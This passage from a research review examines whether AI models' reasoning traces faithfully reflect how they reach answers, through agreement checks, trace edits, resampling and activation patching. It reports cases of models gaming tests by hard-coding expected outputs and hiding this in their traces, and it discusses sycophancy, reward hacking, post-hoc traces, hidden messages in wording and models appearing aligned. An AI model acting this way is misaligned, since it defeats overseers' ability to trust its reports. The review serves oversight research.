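| Trace and answer agree | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 50.8% |
| Trace and answer disagree | 2% | 5% | 0.40 | 28.6% |
| Answer flips to the target | 88% | 5% | 17.6 | 94.6% |
| Answer does not flip to the target | 12% | 95% | 0.13 | 11.2% |

Agreement between a model's trace and its answer is weak evidence that the trace produced the answer, because a competent model that bypasses its trace will nearly always write a matching one. It is much stronger evidence if someone edits the trace to imply a different answer and the model switches to that answer, since a model that ignores its trace is unlikely to do so.

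Collecting more evidence helps the overseer only if the match rates are known accurately. If the 98% and 95% were exactly right and the questions were independent, 98 matches out of 100 would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise confidence from 50% to 77%. But this calculation depends on knowing that bypassing models match 95% of the time and not 98%. If the two rates are equal, each match has a ratio of 1, and no number of matches changes the overseer's confidence.

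The figures for the causal test also rest on assumptions. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training reward based on scrambling the order of a trace's steps, warns that a high causal score may reflect sensitivity to the information an edit adds or removes rather than reliance on the reasoning. Suppose the overseer counted any change of answer as a success, and the answer changed 90% of the time with a model that uses its trace and 40% of the time with a model that is merely disrupted by odd text. The ratio would fall to 2.25, and confidence would reach only 69%.

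Measuring these probabilities requires running both kinds of test on the same items. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does this, using interventions with a known target answer.

### Whether faithfulness requires agreement

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that agreement is necessary for faithfulness. If they are right, a failed agreement check would at least prove that a trace is unfaithful. Whether they are right depends on how faithfulness is defined.

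A model that relies on its rubric but miscounts the entries fails the agreement check even though its grade came from the trace. In the arithmetic task, a model could subtract correctly and then always add 1, answering 0 to 18−19 and 32 to 50−19. Its answers would change with every edit to the step, but its agreement score would be zero. It would also fail the flip-to-target test, because the edited step implies 31 and the model answers 32. Neither measure can distinguish a model that ignores its steps from one that uses them wrongly, unless someone notices the pattern in the errors.

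*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) describes a related case, in which an answer may depend strongly on a trace that is vague or leaves out key steps. A reader could not work out the answer from such a trace, so an agreement check would have nothing to compare with the model's answer, even though that answer depended on the trace.

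Suppose a model works through a medical question and chooses between two close options partly because the prompt mentions a professor's opinion. Its trace gives the medical reasoning but omits the professor's opinion, so a hint test would count it as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such a trace may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced a decision. It adds that an observer may be able to predict the model's answer from a trace that never mentions the hint.

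The objection is reasonable against any demand that a trace report every influence. It is weaker against a hint test, which counts only the cases where the cue changed the answer. A trace that omits the cue in those cases omits the deciding factor, so it fails the requirement of Barez and colleagues that a trace include all the critical causal factors. Someone who asks only whether the medical reasoning contributed to the answer could still accept the trace.

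So an answer can depend on the trace without agreeing with it. Agreement is necessary for a stronger kind of faithfulness, in which the trace is a complete and accurate record of the reasoning up to the answer. If a trace concludes B and the model answers C, the trace leaves out something that affected the answer. The model may have reached C without using the trace, slipped when writing the answer, or corrected its conclusion after the trace ended, and we can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

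### What agreement can still show

Disagreement is still useful evidence. In the invented figures, a mismatch cuts confidence that the trace produced the answer from 50% to under 29%, a much larger change than a match produces. An overseer can also check every output for mismatches without rerunning the model. Checking for agreement is therefore a reasonable way to find traces that deserve a closer look.

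Agreement across many altered questions is stronger evidence than agreement on one. Suppose a model predicts diabetes and its trace cites the patient's glucose level. That single output could come from a model that relies on glucose, one that relies on age but names glucose because it sounds medical, or one that predicts diabetes for everybody. If the experimenter changes only the glucose level in many patients' records, and the predictions change as the traces suggest, the experimenter can rule out the last two.

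The simulatability scores of Mayne and colleagues are based on this reasoning. Their positive results are evidence against the claim that explanations are merely plausible, because a plausible explanation that cited the wrong factor would make predictions worse.

No number of altered questions can rule out the possibility that the model reached its answer without using the trace. It might read the glucose level directly from the prompt, base its answer on that, and separately write a trace that correctly names glucose. The trace would identify what mattered and predict the model's behaviour well, but deleting it would not change the answer.

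### Training models to agree with themselves

Some researchers want to use consistency to shape models as well as to evaluate them. *Position* argues that many failures appear only when someone compares a model's responses to related inputs. A sycophantic answer, for instance, may look sensible until the same question from a user with different views gets a different answer. The paper proposes a consistency function φ, which is 0 when a set of responses fits together and −1 when it does not, and adds its average value to an ordinary training objective L:

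maximise L + λ × E[φ]

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. To apply this to reasoning traces, the developer changes the factors in the question that the trace presented as decisive, and rewards the model if its new answer is what a reader of the trace would expect. One advantage is that a judge can often tell whether two responses are consistent without knowing the right answer to either.

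*Position* acknowledges that a model could satisfy the function in useless ways, such as by making only cautious statements that never contradict one another. It therefore recommends also training for helpfulness or limiting how far the model can drift. It concedes that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee transparency or honesty, because a model might learn a coherent policy of appearing aligned. However, it argues that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency checks cover more situations.

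In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and the broad misconduct that can follow from training on narrow bad examples. But they tended to make sycophancy worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure towards consistency suppresses unstable behaviour and reinforces behaviour that is already stable. Their methods mostly enforced agreement between answers, not between a trace and its answer, but the results are still a reason for caution about trace-answer agreement because a model can be consistently wrong.

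Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, came closer to the proposal. They rewarded traces that let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the alteration removed a cue, the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor caught rose from 12% to 87% on one dataset of logical entailment problems, with false alarms below 3%. The models remained about as susceptible to the cues, so the training had mainly changed what the traces revealed.

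The gains were narrow, however. A combined score for catching influenced answers and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. For more general alterations to the question, predictions improved by about two percentage points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative traces. Training on cues did not carry over to general alterations, or vice versa, so a model can evidently learn to be consistent on one type of question without learning to report its reasoning.

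### What training does to agreement as evidence

Rewarding agreement could weaken it as evidence, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. A model can earn the same reward by making its answer follow its trace or by writing a trace to suit an answer it reached another way. Suppose training raises the match rate from 95% to 99% in models that bypass their traces, and from 98% to 99% in models that use them. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1, so the developer sees better scores but can't use them to tell whether the trace produced the answer.

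Training a model to give answers that match its traces can correct a real fault, and this argument does not imply that such training makes traces less faithful. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers made models more accurate but less likely to give answers that matched their traces. Adding a reward for consistency restored the match and further improved accuracy.

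Yu and colleagues come closest to testing what happens to causal reliance. They deleted any statement of the answer from the trace, then had a separate verifier model answer first from the trace alone and then from the trace and the question together. Their agreement score, Sufficiency of Reasoning, records whether the verifier's two answers match. Their causal score, Causal Importance of Reasoning, measures how much the probability of the original answer shifts when they cut the trace off at successive points.

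When Yu and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only for correct answers, the causal score fell on 19 of 40 tasks and the agreement score fell on 17. Adding a reward for either score generally raised the other as well, without reducing accuracy. To check whether the model was earning the agreement reward by copying the question into its trace, they rescored the traces without paraphrases of the question, and the improvement persisted.

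In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on causal scores. CC-SHAP, which they left out of the training because it was too slow to compute, generally improved too. Reading the traces, they found that most of the gains shared by several trace-editing tests reflected a better fit between the reasoning and the answer. For example, one model had originally chosen "a spa trip" as a good strategy for health while writing that spas might not improve health, but after training its trace supported the choice.

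These results count against the concern that rewarding agreement will merely teach models to write more convincing traces that don't reflect how they reach their answers. However, the results come from small models and use causal scores that count any change from the original answer, not only a change to the target answer. They also compare average scores, which can rise together even if agreement on a particular question has become a less reliable indicator of whether the model used its trace.

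## Editing, cutting and replacing the reasoning trace

Most trace edits in use today go back to four that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice datasets. They collected 100 traces for each question and split them into sentences, with an average of four per trace. They then cut the traces short, added mistakes to them, reworded them or replaced them with dots, and recorded the effect on the answers.

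### Early answering

Early answering tests whether the model reaches its answer before the trace ends. The experimenter empties the trace, restores it one sentence at a time, and compares the model's answer at each stage with its answer after the full trace. If the answers match from the first sentence on, the rest of the trace came after the conclusion, and researchers call it post-hoc reasoning.

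To get a score, Lanham and colleagues plot the share of matching answers against the share of the trace shown, and take the area over the curve (AOC). An AOC of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. An invented example for traces of four sentences might look like this:

| Sentences shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

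The straight lines between the points have average heights of 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%, so the area under the curve is 0.70 and the area over the curve (AOC) is 0.30. A dataset's score is the average AOC across trace lengths, weighted by how common each length is. If 60% of the traces have four sentences and an AOC of 0.30, and the other 40% have three sentences and an AOC of 0.10, the dataset scores 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22.

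The real scores varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

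The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science datasets. A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA had the second-highest area over the curve (AOC), but accuracy rose by only one point.

### Mistakes, filler and rewording

A helper model adds a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the trace. The experimenter deletes everything after that sentence, and the evaluated model continues the trace from there and answers. In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the whole population that own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The helper changed 24% to 20%, and the evaluated model then calculated 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it picked 4.67%.

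The edit clearly affected the answer, but flip-to-target could not apply because the edited trace supported none of the listed options. Also, not all of the helper's errors were plausible mistakes (Lanham and colleagues found that at least 80% were), so some of the unchanged answers may have followed an edit that introduced no real error.

Researchers originally replaced the trace with filler to test whether traces improve accuracy simply by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the content of the traces mattered, not just the extra computation.

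Later researchers count how often the filler changes the answer, which is the FT score described earlier. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a single ellipsis as filler because Zaman and Srivastava (2025) had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. The paper applies this edit to traces that failed the hint test. A changed answer shows that the trace contributed to the original answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

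Rewording a trace tests whether its punctuation or word choice encodes information that helps the model answer but means nothing to a reader. Lanham and colleagues had a paraphrasing model reword the start of each trace without seeing the question, then had the evaluated model finish it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the original wording probably held no important hidden information. Unlike with the other edits, an unchanged result in this test counts in favour of faithfulness.

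### Replacing the trace or the question

Other tests replace the whole trace with one that supports a different answer, or keep the trace and replace the question. For example, if the trace correctly arrives at a perimeter of 30 cm for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the experimenter can keep this trace but change the legs in the question to 6 cm and 8 cm. A model that answers 30 has followed the trace, and one that answers 24 has used the new question instead.

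*CASE* defines the controlled indirect effect (CIE) as the share of answers that change when the trace changes, and the controlled direct effect (CDE) as the share that change when the question changes. Reasoning counts as faithful if the CIE is high and the CDE is low. *CASE* applied both measures, along with early-answering and filler tests, to an ordinary model and a small reasoning model.

| Model and dataset | Early answering | Filler | New trace (CIE) | New question (CDE) |
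|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Easy | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ARC Easy | 0.101 | 0.558 | 0.798 | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.946 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LogiQA | 0.572 | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.414 |

In the first row, Llama almost always gave the same answer to an easy science question when its trace was missing, yet it changed its answer 96% of the time when it got a contrary trace. These results are compatible because the model can answer without a trace but will follow one that it finds in its own output. Removing the trace tests whether the model could have reached its answer without it, while replacing the trace tests whether the answer would follow a different one, so an experimenter needs both tests to answer both questions.

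### Editing the traces of newer models

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so experimenters can ask at what point in the trace the answer becomes fixed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, compares answers the model gives partway through its trace with the predictions of a monitor that reads the same partial trace. It defines performativity as the gap between the two. If the early answers at some point match the final answer 90% of the time, but the monitor can predict it only 50% of the time, the model could already give an answer that was not yet evident from its text.

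Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 frontier models. Their necessity score is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also gave the models single sentences in isolation, and their sufficiency score is the share of these that recover the original answer. They combine the two:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

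On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for an SLRC of 0.86. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8% and a sufficiency of 80.3%, for an SLRC of 0.017. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative, and attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

That explanation is weak because they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly based on its low scores. Some of the scores are also odd. On a sentiment task with only two labels, o4-mini recovered its original label from a single sentence 1.6% of the time. A model guessing without any of the relevant information would recover it about half the time, so something other than lost information must have produced that figure, such as outputs that contained neither label.

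In the study, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 2% without written reasoning to 96% with it, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The remaining sentences may have repeated the missing content or let the model work it out again. Single deletions can therefore badly understate how much a model relies on its trace.

### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

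Jia and colleagues define three properties of a trace, and different edits are relevant to each. They write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer.

| Property | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Cut, corrupt or replace the trace and see whether the answer changes |
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Give a reader only the trace and see whether it determines the answer |
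| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Keep the trace, change the prompt and see whether the answer stays the same |

H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains about the answer after reading the trace. It is 0 if the trace leaves no doubt, and one bit if it leaves two equally likely answers. I(P; A | C) is how much the prompt adds to what the trace already reveals about the answer. (Basu and Chakraborty use "sufficiency" for a single sentence, and count it against the model. For Jia and colleagues it is a merit of the whole trace.)

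A trace can have any of these properties without the others. If the model had memorised the triangle's perimeter, a correct derivation of it would be sufficient but not necessary. If the model relies on both the trace and a professor's opinion that the trace leaves out, the trace may be necessary but incomplete. A model that always answers "A" has trivially complete traces, since nothing in the prompt affects its answer.

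Edits usually have to be redesigned for each task, so Jia and colleagues looked for measures that work on any task. For sufficiency, they have a separate model read the trace, then calculate how uncertain it remains. For the other two properties, they block the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace and measure how much the answer probabilities change, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They also use gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change at each token, to compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's.

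They checked these measures on two reasoning models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so the measures should rank Qwen as more faithful. The uncertainty and gradient measures did, but the KL measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher. This may be because hiding the trace leaves the hint in view, so a model can still give the hinted answer. The check is modest because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. It also uses acknowledgement of the hint as the standard for faithfulness, which is itself an agreement check.

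Jia and colleagues then used the same picture to train models with reinforcement learning. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights. They compared it with ordinary training on three tasks:

- **Arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time.** Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint, mostly without mentioning it. CoT Gradient greatly increased mentions and also improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.
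- **Repairing faulty code to pass visible tests.** Under both methods, models learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. After ordinary training their traces almost never disclosed this, while after CoT Gradient they usually did.
- **Mathematics with no hints during training.** When Jia and colleagues added wrong hints afterwards, both models followed them about equally often. The one trained with CoT Gradient kept mentioning them, at a rate of around 90% on the looser of two definitions, while the other mentioned them less and less as training went on.

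In the arithmetic task they also ran a direct causal test, changing the hint in either the prompt or the trace and comparing the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, changes to the prompt came to matter more than changes to the trace. With CoT Gradient, changes to the trace mattered at least about as much as changes to the prompt, which suggests that the method did more than teach the model to mention hints. But more disclosure did not always come with better behaviour, as the models in the code task still cheated, though more openly.

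### Cutting where the answer seems settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for individual steps that the answer does not depend on. At each step they used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the trace had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

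Li and colleagues classed 58.0% of the 168,302 detected mismatches as confabulated steps, meaning that the probability had almost stopped changing while the trace continued. This label refers only to timing. A step written after the answer has formed could still matter, for example by confirming the answer, so they tested these steps by cutting the trace.

The experiment used 2,088 traces in which confabulated steps were the only kind of mismatch. Each trace was cut at the suspect step, one or two steps away, and at a random step, and the model was asked for an answer after each cut. Because all three cuts came from the same trace, the difficulty of the question could not explain any difference in accuracy. Accuracy after a cut at the suspect step was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a random cut, but only 2.8 points higher than after a neighbouring cut. The difference between suspect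 and neighbouring cuts varied greatly from task to task.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at suspect step minus accuracy at neighbouring step |
|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning, only 39 traces) | +10.3 points |
| BBH Logical Deduction | +8.0 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | −4.5 |

The last three differences are not statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that text after the commitment is often padding on tasks with simple answers, but that on MATH-500 and similar benchmarks the model may still be computing.

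The cuts are weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests. In each trace, Li and colleagues chose the suspect step at which the correct answer was most probable, so we would expect a cut there to do better than a cut elsewhere even if the step contributed nothing. A random cut may fall before the model has worked out the answer, which would explain why the difference is larger for random cuts. The experiment also compares shortened traces with each other, not with the full trace.

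A second experiment avoids some of these problems. In 1,733 traces, Li and colleagues replaced the suspect step with the same amount of text from another trace and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring or random step in the same way lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The suspect steps seem to matter less than others, although the other steps also mattered little individually. PrOntoQA was again an exception, as replacing the suspect step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

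One of their predictions failed. They had expected steps where the answer's probability suddenly jumps to be essential, because the jump might reflect hidden computation. Cutting there also gave better answers than cutting nearby, by 4.6 points. They now think the jump marks the moment when the answer becomes fixed, and that the model doesn't need the text after it.

### Easy questions and the accuracy confound

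A model that can answer a question in a single pass will give the same answer with or without its trace. Lanham and colleagues found the lowest AOC, 0.02, on ARC Easy, where the model was already most accurate. They also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they wrote a trace. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They read this as a sign that larger models' traces are less faithful, but noted that larger models may need traces less.

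Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often pick the same letter regardless of the question, which makes their answers match for a trivial reason. To correct for this, they divided the match rate by a baseline:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. N is the share on which the model, answering without a trace, picks the same letter before and after the experimenter shuffles the options. The score is U divided by N. On four-option questions, a model that always picks A has a U and an N of 100%, so its score is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has a U of 100%, but shuffling leaves the right option at the same letter a quarter of the time,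 so its N is 25% and its score is 4.

Before this correction, unfaithfulness had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 is a perfect fit), but afterwards the relation was strong (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may largely reflect accuracy, and advise against using it to measure faithfulness. The invented example shows that some of the correlation comes from the formula itself, since a model that knows the answers gets a low N. The original measure is still flawed, though, because it would give both invented models the same score.

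Their criticism concerns the comparison with and without a trace, not the full AOC. It probably largely applies to AOC too, because Lanham and colleagues found that the simple comparison predicted how the datasets ranked by AOC. A low score on an easy question therefore shows that the model did not need the trace, but not that the trace misdescribes its reasoning. One remedy is to test only questions that the model gets wrong without a trace. Some reliance on the trace is then almost guaranteed, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the trace matter.

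### Silent repairs

An answer can also stay the same because the model corrected the edit. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* (2025) describes an experiment by Gao (2023) that changed a number by up to 3 in one step of an arithmetic solution. Some GPT models still reached the correct answer. They may have ignored the written steps, or they may have used them, checked the altered number against the question and corrected it.

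Letting the model continue the trace helps to separate these cases. If it writes that the question gave 24% and not 20%, the correction is in the text, and a reader can follow how the model reached its answer. The stance check that Han and colleagues use in RFEval allows for such open corrections. Early answering and filler tests force an immediate answer, so they cannot reveal them.

If the model returns to the right answer without comment, something outside the visible text must have determined that answer, so the trace was a poor guide to that run. This doesn't show that the model ignored its original trace. It might work from its written steps whenever they fit the question, and go back to the question only when the two conflict.

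### Text the model would not have written

The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) compares trace edits to a strange psychology experiment. The experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France, where everyone speaks Italian, and then begin a sentence naming the language most commonly spoken in Paris. You get your voice back just before the last word and have to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you contradict what you have just said, and the experimenter records your reasoning as unfaithful. To pass the test, you have to say "Italian", which you know is false.

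The example combines two objections. The question is easy enough to answer without the reasoning, and the inserted text is something the speaker would never have produced, so the reaction to it may reveal little about the speaker's ordinary reasoning. Training models to be truthful particularly favors the answer "French".

Resampling is meant to address the second objection. The experimenter stops the trace just before the sentence of interest and, instead of supplying a replacement, lets the model write its own alternatives, each followed by a new continuation and an answer. If 80 of 100 continuations from the original sentence end in B, but only 30 of 100 do when the model has written something different in its place, the sentence raised the chance of B by 50 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) both use resampling. According to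 Basu and Chakraborty, *Thought Anchors* uses 100 continuations to estimate the importance of each sentence, and picks out sentences in which the model plans or backtracks.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 200 sentences with 100 continuations each needs 20,000 runs. It also cannot show what would follow from a sentence that the model never writes, and it cannot measure a sentence's effect if every alternative makes the same point in other words. Planting an error in the trace can test those cases, but the resulting trace is artificial. When the two methods give different results for the same sentence, resampling is the better guide to how the model normally behaves.

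### Changed answers and copied conclusions

When editing a trace changes the answer, the model may have copied the edited conclusion without using the reasoning before it, because the end of a trace usually states the answer. Such copying may explain much of the effect when *CASE* gives Llama a contrary trace. Lanham and colleagues avoided the problem in their rewording test by paraphrasing only the start of each trace, because a paraphrase of the whole would have revealed the answer. Yu and colleagues likewise deleted statements of the answer before scoring.

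Odd or missing text can also disrupt a model. One safeguard is to make a comparable edit that should have no effect, such as a paraphrase or a replacement at another step, and subtract any effect it has from the effect of the real edit. Another safeguard is flip-to-target, which is easiest to apply when a rule links the trace to the answer, as in the graded rubric.

Even a flip to the target shows only that the altered text can control the model's answer. In the original run, the model might have reached its answer from the question first and then written steps to match. It could still calculate from a new value when the experimenter changes one of those steps. Whether the original text controlled the answer depends on whether the model would have answered differently without it. Early answering tests this, so an experimenter learns more by combining it with a contrary trace than from either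 test alone.

### Whether the case against traces is overstated

nostalgebraist also objects to what these experiments count as faithfulness. They test whether the answer depends on the trace alone, with no contribution from anywhere else. A trace can fail this test and still be accurate, if the model reaches a conclusion internally and then reports it twice, once in the trace and once in the answer. A trace can also pass and be misleading, if the model has hidden a message in its wording. People, too, leave out many of the influences on their decisions when they explain them, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless.

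The post also makes a positive argument for traces. When writing a trace improves accuracy and writing dots does not, the content of the trace must be doing some of the work, and a person can read that content. Researchers who study model internals accept much less. They often find that when they disable one component, others compensate, and they do not conclude from this that the component had no function. (nostalgebraist has since withdrawn part of the post's account of the hint test, but not its overall conclusion.)

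This is a good reply to anyone who takes a low AOC as a sign of deception, but it is weaker against evidence from hint tests, where the trace omits the deciding factor. The positive argument also applies only to questions on which the trace improves accuracy, and the results for Kimi show that even on those questions the benefit may not depend on any particular sentence.

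## Intervening on activations and weights

When researchers edit a trace, the model can compare the changed text with the question and correct it. Researchers with full access to a model can instead leave the text alone and change the model's activations or weights. Activation patching replaces some of the model's internal values during one run with values from another run. Unlearning changes the weights to remove information stated in a step of the trace.

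### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through the layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, write its value at token position i after layer l as:

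h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The attention term, a, comes from several attention heads that work in parallel, each gathering different information from the current position and earlier ones. The term m comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

These vectors are activations, and they change with the input. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, which stay the same for every input.

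A run therefore produces a grid of vectors, one for each position and layer. Attention in layer 9 takes its input from layer 8, so changing the vector at position 40 after layer 8 can affect later tokens only through layer 9 and above. The information those tokens took from position 40 in the first eight layers stays the same.

### One patch, step by step

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses lookup questions about made-up names, so the model cannot know the answers from training. A question in this format might list the facts "The mentor of Blick is Dorp", "The neighbour of Dorp is Fenn" and "The neighbour of Grum is Hask", then ask for the neighbour of Blick's mentor. A patch on the first step goes as follows:

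1. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt. In this clean run it writes "Step 1: Dorp", then "Step 2: Fenn", and answers Fenn.
2. The experimenter changes the first fact to "The mentor of Blick is Grum" and runs the model again. In this counterfactual run it writes Grum, then Hask, and answers Hask.
3. The experimenter saves, or caches, the activations at the tokens where the model wrote "Grum", after a chosen layer such as layer 8.
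4. The experimenter goes back to the original prompt and the clean trace up to "Step 1: Dorp", and overwrites the layer-8 activations at "Dorp" with the cached ones. The text still says "Dorp".
5. The model continues from there, writing the second step and an answer.
6. The experimenter scores the answer. Hask is a flip to the target, Fenn is unchanged, and anything else is a disruption.

The original prompt has to include the fact about Grum's neighbour, because otherwise the model could not work out the target.

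The study had 250 questions that needed two to six lookups. It patched only clean runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-4B, patching a step at layer 8 changed the answer to the target in 76.9% of 851 attempts. Editing the text of the same steps changed it more often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate for patching at the best middle layer was 54.8%.

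The smaller model's rate fell from 68.4% on two-lookup questions to 29.7% on six-lookup ones, which the paper interprets as steps becoming decorative when problems get harder. The last step may also contribute to the drop. It names the answer, so after a patch there the model only has to repeat the new name, and it makes up half of a two-lookup trace's steps but only a sixth of a six-lookup trace's.

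### Restoration, damage and flip-to-target

Many patching studies work in the opposite direction. They start from a corrupted run, in which a change to the input has spoiled the answer, and insert activations from the clean run to see how much of the original result comes back:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.65 after the patch. Restoration is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75, so the patched activations recovered three-quarters of the probability that the corruption removed. A restoration of 0 means the patch left the probability unchanged, and a negative value means it lowered the probability further. Restoration becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, a patched value of 0.56 gives a restoration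 of 3.

Other studies put foreign activations into a clean run and measure the damage, such as a fall in accuracy. Damage shows that the overwritten activations mattered, but anything that confuses the model also causes damage. In the lookup example, a damage score would count any answer except Fenn as damage, even a name that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Flip-to-target counts only patches that make the model answer Hask. The model is unlikely to give that answer unless it takes Grum from the patched position and looks up Grum's neighbour, so the result shows both that the step mattered and what information it carried. Patches on Qwen3-4B's steps produced a wrong answer other than Hask in up to 19% of attempts, depending on the layer, and a damage score would have counted all of these.

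### Controls and the choice of layer

Even when an intervention changes the model's answer to the target answer, the result needs a baseline, because the experimenter has inserted information used to produce that answer. The study of lookup questions included four controls.

| Control | What the experimenter patches | What it checks | Result for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | The same activations, at a place that does not state a step | Whether the position matters | 8.9% to 12.5% flip to the target |
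| Prompt fact | The changed name, into the original fact in the prompt | How many flips are achievable | 83% flip to the target |
| After the answer | The same activations, once the answer is written | Whether the scoring works | 0% flip |
| Unrelated donor | A name from another question that is absent from this prompt | Whether the model repeats any name it receives | 1% to 15% switch to the donor |

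The prompt-fact patch is a positive control. Changing the fact itself flips only 83% of answers, so we shouldn't expect a patch on a step to reach 100%. The paper reports that step patches reach about 96% of the prompt-fact rate, but their 76.9% flip rate divided by 83% is closer to 93%. The random-position rate shows that the inserted name has some effect even in the wrong place, probably because it can still influence later tokens from there.

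The measured effect depends heavily on which layer is patched. In Qwen3-4B the flip rate was 78.3% at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, probably because information from the step had already passed to later tokens in lower layers. An experimenter who patched only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on the steps.

Patching a very early layer is not very different from replacing the word at the patched position, because the activations there still mostly encode which word it is. The main result therefore uses layer 8. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the study aligns them from the end, which cuts off part of the longer name and may cause some patches to fail.

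### Patching the causes of an answer and its explanation

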